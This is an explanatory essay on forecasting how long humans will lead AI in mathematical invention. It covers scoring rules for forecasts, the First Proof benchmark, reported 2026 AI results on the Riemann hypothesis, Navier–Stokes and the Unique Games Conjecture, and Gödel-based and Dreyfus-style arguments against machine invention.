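# Forecasting how long humans will keep an edge over AI in mathematical invention

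## Mathematical invention, predicted limits and calibration

Mathematical invention means producing new mathematical questions, conjectures, definitions, theories, constructions and proofs. For most of history only people did this. Early computers mostly calculated, but AI systems now do some of the inventing. Mathematicians, philosophers and programmers have often predicted that machines would not do certain things in mathematics, and machines have since done some of them. A forecast of how long only people will do the rest needs a clear definition of the event being predicted and a way to score the forecast afterwards.

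### What mathematicians do when they invent

Part of mathematical invention is asking questions, as when Johann Bernoulli asked along which curve a small heavy body gets from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. Another part is conjecturing, which means proposing that something unproved is probably true. Pierre de Fermat noticed that 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 are prime and conjectured that the formula that generates them, 2^(2^n) + 1, gives a prime for every n. Leonhard Euler found a counterexample, a single case that refutes a general claim, when he showed that the next number in the series, 4,294,967,297, is 641 times 6,700,417. Mathematicians also construct specific objects with required properties, and a counterexample is one kind of construction. Proving is the part that outsiders know best. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that multiplying together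 any finite list of primes and adding one gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list.

Defining new concepts attracts less notice. In the sixteenth century, Girolamo Cardano began to calculate with square roots of negative numbers, which seemed absurd under the algebra of his time, and so gave mathematics a new kind of object. Theory building creates a whole framework of such concepts. Bernoulli's puzzle about one curve grew into the calculus of variations, a general method for finding the curve or function that minimizes or maximizes some quantity.

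*The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (Hadamard, 1945), a classic study, discusses both Cardano and Bernoulli. It takes from a lecture by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré the idea that invention consists of choosing. In this account, ideas form an enormous number of combinations, nearly all of them worthless, and only the few promising ones reach the inventor's conscious mind. J. S. Joel, in a passage reprinted in MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind*, summarizes the process as four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification.

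Simple arithmetic supports the point about numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) start with k true statements, join every pair with "and", and repeat the step on the results. After j rounds there are roughly k^(2^j) statements. Ten statements and five rounds give about 10^32 true statements, none of them worth reading. Poincaré and Hadamard also held that mathematicians use a sense of beauty to choose among combinations, mostly unconsciously. The evidence for that is weaker, since it consists largely of mathematicians' reports of their own thinking.

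Mathematical invention also involves choosing what to work on. Hadamard gave research topics to students who asked for one, but he provisionally classed those students as second rate. He added that the worth of a choice can take a long time to show, as when the Greeks studied the ellipse some two thousand years before Johannes Kepler needed it for the orbits of the planets. This delay matters for forecasting because a proof is easy to date, but mathematicians may need decades to agree that a question or a theory was a good one.

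### Why the gap is several gaps

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians try AI systems on problems that they have solved themselves but never posted online. Its founders' paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), divides research into creating and selecting questions, developing theories and definitions for approaching them, and finding and proving the answers. Its example is the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to find a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. The project's next paper, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), draws research as a cycle, which fits Hadamard's remark that solving any problem raises new ones.

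First Proof tests only the last of these activities, finding and proving answers. The organisers consider conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proofs, but as of June 2026 they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure an AI system's ability to produce them. The best measurements therefore cover only one part of invention. Good results there, such as AI systems giving passing answers to seven of the ten problems in the second batch, do not measure the other parts.

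Among human mathematicians, skill at proving has usually brought other mathematical skills with it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that progress on one goal of mathematics has historically brought progress on the others. For example, solving a hard problem produces a new technique, students learn it, and a theory grows. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a measure of progress overall. Tao expects this link to weaken once people and machines optimise hard for solved problems alone. If he is right, AI could catch up with humans at proving years before it does at theory building, but if the link holds for machines too, it may catch up at both at nearly the same time. Nobody has yet tested which of these is more likely.

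Separate records for each part of mathematical invention would help. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of AI-assisted results in information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) use one scale for who formulated the problem and another for how the AI contributed to the solution. A result gets the top grade for formulation only if a person gave just broad guidance about the field and the system both identified the question and gave a substantive account of why it was new and mattered. A variant of a human question does not qualify. As of October 2026, they judged that AI was changing the solution stage most directly and that its effect on formulation remained unclear. Barkeshli and Freedman's group set ten criteria for an autonomous discoverer, only one of which is proving. The agent must also propose definitions, pick out a small number of its results as discoveries, produce a research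 programme, and keep finding new things when it runs in a loop on its own output.

Each part of invention also has more than one standard for when AI can do it. Tao writes the general claim about AI capability as a template: some tools, at some expense, with some supervision, will do some tasks in some fields, with some rate of success and at some level of quality. The forecast date depends on how each "some" is specified. Three versions come up constantly, and people often conflate them.

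- *As good as the best humans* is a standard of quality. The second First Proof batch asked whether expert referees would accept a solution with at most minor revisions, on problems whose known proofs ran to eight pages or fewer. A system can pass that test and still fall well short of Perelman.
- *Without human help* is a standard of autonomy. For some of the first First Proof problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* were the best of a few attempts, and people did the picking. If invention is choice, then that help touches the heart of the matter. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) distinguishes five levels of AI involvement in research, from none at all to fully autonomous loops, and one project can use several of them.
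- *At lower cost* is a standard of economics. Tao puts the computing cost of the second batch at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, which is cheap beside a mathematician's salary. A machine that needed ten million dollars to produce one good theory would meet the standard of quality and leave theorists in work.

A system could cross these lines in almost any order.

### Three forms of predicted limit

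A predicted limit is a claim that AI will not do some stated thing, and a breach occurs when AI does it. These claims come in three forms, and different evidence counts against each.

The boldest prediction is that machines will never be able to do some part of mathematical invention. Poincaré thought the rules for choosing good combinations were too delicate to state, and asked, in words that Hadamard repeats, "how can we imagine a sieve capable of applying them mechanically?" One clear counterexample would refute such a limit. Each decade without one makes the limit more believable, but only an argument of principle could prove it.

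"Not before 2040" is a more modest claim. A breach before 2040 would refute it, and otherwise it is correct, even if a breach follows a week later. It is harder to judge when an achievement takes years to recognise. If a machine publishes a definition in 2038 and mathematicians come to value it only in 2050, the forecaster and the critic will need to have agreed beforehand which year counts.

The third form is "not with this method". The best-known example is the dispute over whether today's kind of AI will reach general intelligence if companies simply add computing power and data, or whether it needs fundamentally new ideas. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe this dispute in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In a strong version of the sceptical view, present systems also lack the creativity to invent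 the designs that would succeed them. Sarma's group would check whether the gains from training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to novel tasks. Brittle performance on those tasks would favour the sceptics.

Only a result from the method itself can refute a predicted limit on that method, so the test depends on what counts as part of the method. Tian and Narayanan describe systems in which a language model works inside an automatic loop with program execution, evaluators and search. If such a system produces a theorem, one observer will credit scaling and another will credit the loop for the new idea. Both can keep their opinions unless they defined in advance what the method includes.

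Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question came out yes or no. Their wording can matter more than any fact about AI. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median predicted date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median for the full automation of labour.

### Where a probability comes from

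Careful forecasters usually attach a probability to a predicted limit, such as a 90% chance that before 2035 no AI will originate a theory that universities teach to graduate students. They often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of similar past cases, called the reference class.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI broke 60 of 100 predicted limits of all kinds before their stated dates, but only one of five limits on theory building. The broad class gives a 60% chance of a breach, and the narrow class gives 20%. The narrow class is more similar to the case being forecast, but one more breach in it would have doubled its estimate to 40%. No formula removes this trade-off, so a sensible forecaster tries several classes and checks how much the estimates differ.

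Incomplete records also distort the rate. Tao warns that the public evidence on AI in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and stay quiet about failures. Calculating a rate requires both. The second First Proof batch provides them, since its organisers fixed the ten problems before the test and published every result. A count of old predictions should likewise include the limits that still stand, which statisticians call censored cases.

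### Marking a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about one in five happens. Calibration alone is cheap, however, because a person who gives the overall base rate to every question will have it and will have told nobody anything. The other virtue is resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. (The word is unlucky, since forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known.)

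The Brier score and the logarithmic score each reward both virtues at once, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Three hypothetical forecasters answer ten questions on whether AI will do certain things in mathematics by the end of a year. Five come out yes. Forecaster A gives every question 50%. Forecaster B gives 80% to five questions, four of which come out yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which comes out yes. Forecaster C gives 99% to the questions B put at 80%, and 1% to the rest.

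| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% throughout | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| B | 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% and 1% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. B has both, and gets the best Brier and log scores. C has the same resolution as B but is badly calibrated, since events it forecast at 99% happened only 80% of the time. The Brier score still ranks C above A, but the log score ranks C last because it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong far more severely. If C had said 100% and been wrong once, its log score penalty would have been infinite, and a forecaster who says "never" takes the same risk.

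The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were to begin with. For C that is 0.036 − 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.196. Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

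### What a surprise can prove

Suppose a forecaster gave a 5% chance that an AI system would settle a certain conjecture by December, and it did. The forecaster may still be well calibrated, because about one in twenty of the events given a 5% chance should happen. This result alone would refute only a forecast of 0%, but it is evidence of poor calibration. Suppose we were 90% sure that the forecaster's 5% events happen 5% of the time, and thought the only alternative was that they happen half the time. The outcome is ten times likelier under the alternative, so by Bayes' rule our confidence drops from 90% to about 47%.

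A longer record gives better evidence about calibration. A calibrated forecaster who puts the chance of a breach at 5% on each of twenty independent questions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one breach, but only a 1.6% chance of seeing four or more. Four breaches would therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration.

That conclusion depends on the events being independent. Suppose one year in ten brings a breakthrough model, and that each of the twenty events has a 41% chance in such a year and a 1% chance in an ordinary year. The average is still 5%, so the forecaster is still calibrated. But because the breaches now cluster in breakthrough years, the chance of four or more is about 10%, six times what it was under independence.

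Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of questions, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two outcomes. Here r is about 0.3, so the twenty questions provide about as much information about calibration as three independent ones. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of general AI lacks resolved questions for checking calibration. Correlation makes the shortage worse, since seemingly separate questions about algebra, geometry and number theory may all depend on the release of the same model.

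## What AI could and could not do in mathematics by December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had proved, or helped people prove, several of the most famous open statements in mathematics, all of them posed by people. There was much less evidence on whether AI could ask good questions or build theories.

The change was fast. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a public lecture at the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson (2026) recalls preparing slides in early May to convince working mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research.

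### Unpublished problems and human referees

First Proof uses only problems whose proofs are unpublished, so a system cannot have memorised the answers. The first round, in February 2026, was a trial run for the second. The organisers published ten problems that had proofs of at most five pages, let anyone work on them for a week and then released the proofs. They did not grade the entries or verify how much human help each had, so the round gives no success rate.

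For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every test themselves. They first had contributors try their problems on several public models with a thirty-minute limit, and kept ten that none of the models solved. They then tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is a program that calls public models many times. Each system received the ten problems once, with no further interaction, and had 24 hours to answer. Two or three expert referees judged each answer without knowing which system had written it.

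The seven passes out of ten combine the results of all four systems, so no single system necessarily solved seven problems. On two of the other three problems, the referees saw a possible approach that would take substantial human effort to repair. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. The sample is also small. If the ten problems were drawn at random from many similar ones, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 40% to 89%.

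The referees' comments are more informative about invention than the score. On three problems, a system found an argument that differed from the human proof, and one of these arguments, on differential equations with random terms, impressed the referees. Another problem resembled one that its contributor had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and several answers reused the paper's wording and even its labels without citing it. The referees complained repeatedly that the systems set out routine steps in great detail but explained the hardest ones too briefly.

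These results describe models that the public could use in May 2026. The organisers planned a third round for August to October.

### From unit distances to fluids

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, and as the start of an extraordinary six months.

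By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, whenever that determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first. To check a counterexample, one computes the determinant and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this check is extremely quick and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example. The model must therefore have narrowed the search somehow, but the finished formula does not show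 how.

The September results were about the motion of fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water flows, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September. The solution is a flow that breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on it.

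OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that verifying the 166-page paper took 17 hours, and estimates by a rule of thumb that people would have needed about 132,800. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written paper may be learning a different argument.

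Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related work, and we know more about who did what in it. They proved that flows without viscosity, which obey the Euler equations, can also break down under a smooth force. Their strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explains, it builds a solution in stages by adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially, so that it dominates in time for the next stage. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with a force that was not fully smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster extended it to a smooth force with what Tao calls significant AI input, then spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form.

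On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force from the Navier–Stokes result, again with heavy use of AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. The Navier–Stokes proof again followed a route that specialists had expected, according to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The route is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. AI made it possible to carry out a strategy that people had already devised.

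### One prompt each for 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Humans therefore gave little guidance on each problem, far less than Alpöge and Buckmaster gave.

The best-known result of that day was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, in which each constraint links two of them so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than a small fraction. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.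 The proof implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9.3%. With so many problems, chance alone would move that figure by less than one percentage point either way. The bigger problem is that the 372 include partial progress, so the rate for complete solutions is lower. Counts of the release also differ. Quanta Magazine reported 377 results, according to Torres's summary, while Williams gives 706.

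OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). That percentage does not show how many problems have such code, because there are nearly two papers for every result. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) accuses OpenAI of splitting 372 results across 719 files, the number left after the withdrawals, and of failing to credit earlier ideas.

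The rate also comes from a single attempt at each problem, so it doesn't show how many problems the model would settle with repeated attempts. If every problem had an independent 9.3% chance of being settled on each attempt, ten attempts would settle about 62% of the list (1 − 0.907^10). If the model instead always settled the easiest 9.3% and never the rest, ten attempts would still settle 9.3%. These cases lead to very different forecasts of how many more problems the model would settle with more computing power.

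The 9.3% is a rough estimate of the chance that this model, asked once, will make publishable progress on a problem drawn from this list. It is lower than the seven out of ten in First Proof, but that doesn't mean AI got worse. An open problem, unlike those in First Proof, may have no short proof, or its statement may be false. The 9.3% doesn't measure human ability either, since a list of open problems leaves out everything people have already solved. We can infer little from it about any particular famous conjecture, and nothing about whether the model could have drawn up a worthwhile list itself.

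### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood family. These zeros, the points where the function equals zero, determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

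Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no mathematical paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independently written programs then checked the underlying proof, and two of these programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which a second checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

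*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives a simple outline of the argument. It starts with a weighted sum over the primes up to y, minus the sum's expected size. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference, and the wave's height grows like y^β, where β is the real part of the zero. The proof shows that combinations of such sums stay below a bound only slightly higher than y^(1/2), across long stretches of arbitrarily large y. A zero with β above 1/2 would make them exceed this bound, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so none has β below 1/2 either. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

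*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of who supplied which idea. The account begins with an analogy to function fields, a simpler setting in which mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago. Sergei Stepanov's argument for that case relies on multiplicity, roughly the fact that a function can vanish several times over at one point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he says that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. He and Claude then looked at chains of theta lifts, an established way of carrying highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another, with each lift imitating one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed the length of the chain, about √X lifts for a sum over primes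 up to X. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of the work.

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a determinant from OpenAI's release, in the style of Stepanov's argument. OpenAI's AI supplied this idea, a person saw what it might be good for, and another company's AI did most of the technical work.

This account deserves some caution because Alpöge is its main source and his employer sells Claude. But it is specific, and in much of it he is modest about his own part. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill at steering AI and how much from better models and more computing power, and supposes it was some of both.

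Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that in August Claude failed to prove the hypothesis and made progress on a related problem instead. Between August and November, OpenAI published its determinant and Alpöge spent weeks on the problem. The model may also have changed, so we cannot say which of these explains the later success. The proof therefore meets a high standard of quality but not the standard of working without human help. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasts these months of expert guidance with the single prompts that produced most of OpenAI's October results.

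People were also trying without AI. On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Within about eight hours, readers had found and reported problems in it with the help of AI models.

Nobody had a complete proof for human readers by early December. Alpöge held back the written versions, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but states that it does not derive the argument's central arithmetic bound. But within five days Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had cut the formal proof to less than a two-hundredth of its original length.

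| Version | Date (2026) | Length | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | about 17 million lines | complete, checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, version 2 | 22 November | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses unproved |
| Sernau's readable Lean edition | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | complete |
| Sernau's compact Lean edition | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | complete, checked |
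| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | a short paper | central bound unproved |

The shorter versions make it more likely that the proof rests on a compact idea that people will eventually understand. We cannot yet tell from them whether that idea amounts to a new theory.

### Questions, concepts and theories

AI had not shown comparable strength in choosing questions. Riemann, Erdős and other people posed the problems behind the year's famous results, and the October model worked from a list it was given. The August episode is a partial exception. Anthropic describes Claude's new result as an unintended byproduct of the request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. It had recognized that a result it was not looking for was worth keeping, which is a small part of what Poincaré meant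 by choosing, but finding a byproduct while working on a famous question still falls short of starting a new line of research.

The evidence on constructions is much better. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, judged that OpenAI's proof contains a completely new construction. Someone who has spent years on a problem knows most of what others have tried, so her judgment is strong evidence that the construction was not already in the literature. But Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that the model is not building new branches of mathematics. His remark is more credible because OpenAI would gain from the opposite claim.

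Both can be right, because a construction can be entirely new and still only settle the question it was built for. A branch of mathematics has to keep producing questions and methods for people who do not care about the original problem. The Unique Games proof is good evidence against the view that AI only reuses existing constructions, but weak evidence that AI can build theories.

The Riemann hypothesis should have been a better test. According to Williams, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution will need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The first readings of the proof point to a new connection. Tao's initial impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory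 and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Some critics would call joining these human-built theories recombination, not invention, although human mathematicians have done some of their most admired work by joining distant theories. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas of wider use.

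Inventing a single concept is easier than building a theory, and computer programs arguably managed it decades ago. *Refactorable Numbers* (Colton, 1999) describes a concept that the program HR produced. A whole number is refactorable if the number of its divisors divides it. Twelve, for example, has six divisors, and six divides twelve. Colton proved theorems about these numbers, and other mathematicians later added more. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined the same numbers in 1990 under another name, but HR reached the concept independently. The concept has remained a curiosity. Programs can easily produce new definitions, but it is hard to find one that changes what other mathematicians do.

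By that standard, the best candidate is the method behind the Riemann proof. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math (2026) extended what it calls the method of Alpöge and Claude to a wider family of functions, in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The paper reuses the proof's central device, a determinant of repeated theta lifts that the proof bounds from above and below. The extension also needed a new geometric setting for comparing these bounds, and it relies on three deep theorems that people had proved earlier. Holtz also works with repeated theta lifts. OpenAI's October determinant is an earlier example, since Alpöge and Claude built on it within weeks.

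So others have taken up ideas that AI at least partly supplied. It is less clear how much evidence this gives of theory building. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument are human inventions, and Alpöge helped bring them together. Axiom Math builds AI provers, so its paper does not show that human mathematicians have absorbed the method. All the follow-up work concerns the Riemann hypothesis or its close relatives. The case for a new theory would be much stronger if someone used long chains of theta lifts to solve a quite different kind of problem.

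Another paper from the autumn shows a more ordinary division of labour, in which a person chose the target and the strategy and the machine produced the proofs. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, took the strategy of recent work on Artin's primitive root conjecture and used the program AxiomProver to generate and verify proofs of a more general theorem: for every number field, the associated zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The Riemann proof soon superseded this result for the ordinary zeta function, but Thorner's theorem covers every number field, including many that Axiom Math's paper does not cover.

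No one, including First Proof's organisers, has a controlled test that would settle how good AI is at theory building. The evidence is a handful of cases that became known because they succeeded. We do not know how many unwanted concepts AI systems have proposed, so we cannot calculate a success rate like the one for the 4,000 problems.

Poor exposition adds to the difficulty. Huiberts argues that ideas do not enter the mathematical canon until someone explains them properly, with credit for what was already known. OpenAI's manuscripts were hard enough to read that *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. After a burst of work on ruling out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed that people use AI to explore such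 arguments through an older, related problem, with human understanding as the goal. If any of the October manuscripts contains a concept worth building on, mathematicians will probably find it through efforts like these.

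## Arguments that machines cannot invent mathematics

Nobody has a good test of theory building, so some people have tried to show by argument alone that machines cannot build theories. If such an argument were sound, forecasters would not need to count cases. The best-known arguments start from a theorem of logic, the nature of human skill, the way language models learn, or the limits of automatic checking.

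### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The first theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, is that for any consistent formal system F that can do a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements F can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that F cannot prove its own consistency.

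Gödel's proof constructs a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the formal system F". If F proved G, F could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Any machine that proves statements of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
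2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove.
3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument, concluding that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find out what is true. A sound algorithm never gives a false answer. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) discusses his conclusion. Even if Penrose is right, mathematicians could be using an algorithm that sometimes errs, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. His conclusion therefore doesn't rule out language models, which make mistakes.

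The weak point in Lucas's argument is step 3. A person can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To establish G itself, which F can't do, the person has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to match a mathematician. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, trusted the axioms on which he was building arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction.

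Humans are not known to be consistent either. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, observe that people hold inconsistent beliefs and cope with them, and that nobody has ever written down a Gödel sentence for a human. They think the argument tacitly assumes that a real computer program is more like a perfect formal reasoner than like a person. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Alan Turing had already suggested a way around the argument, which was to give up the hope that an intelligent machine would be consistent.

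The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a related objection by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make them better mathematicians than Lucas.

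Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. The logician Koellner stresses that Gödel did not think his theorems alone showed that the mind cannot be mechanised. Most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose less than fully convincing, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), although they disagree about what is wrong with them.

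That disagreement matters little for mathematical invention. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) separates choosing the assumptions for a question from supplying the argument, and applies Gödel's theorem only to the second. People choose assumptions fallibly and without precise rules, and the theorem does not show that a machine could not do the same. Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would imply only that a consistent machine will never prove its own Gödel sentence, but Claude did not have to do that to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala extract a more modest, testable prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, which programmers will have to deal with.

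### Other impossibility theorems

Other theorems do set limits on machines, but they usually apply to people too, or concern only the worst case. For example, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whether it has whole-number solutions. This result, which settled David Hilbert's tenth problem, rules out a single method for all such equations. Mathematicians have no such method either, and a machine may still solve nearly every equation that anyone cares about.

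According to the No Free Lunch theorems, all methods of learning from examples do equally well on average if all possible problems are equally likely (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Impossibility Results in AI*). Suppose every sequence of eight binary digits is equally likely and a program has seen 0101010. Two sequences begin that way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so no method can predict the last digit correctly more than half the time.

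The philosopher Bruce Edmonds used these theorems to argue that no intelligence can be better than average in every circumstance. Armstrong and Sotala point out that a program could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet. Mathematics is also full of regularities, so its problems are nothing like a uniform random sample.

Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the impossibility theorems in their survey are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the theorems about deduction rule out 100% guarantees. Such theorems are a reason for an engineer not to promise a program that is always right, but a forecaster can't tell from them whether machines will match mathematicians by a given date, since mathematicians make mistakes too.

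### Dreyfus and skill without rules

Like Poincaré, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write down the rules behind good choices. He extended this doubt to human skill in general in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Dreyfus observed that a chess master sees at once which moves matter, without working through a list of rules. He held that people acquire this kind of expert skill by having bodies and dealing with real situations, and that much of it can't be written down as facts and rules. The AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols, so Dreyfus concluded that they would do well on simple problems and then stall.

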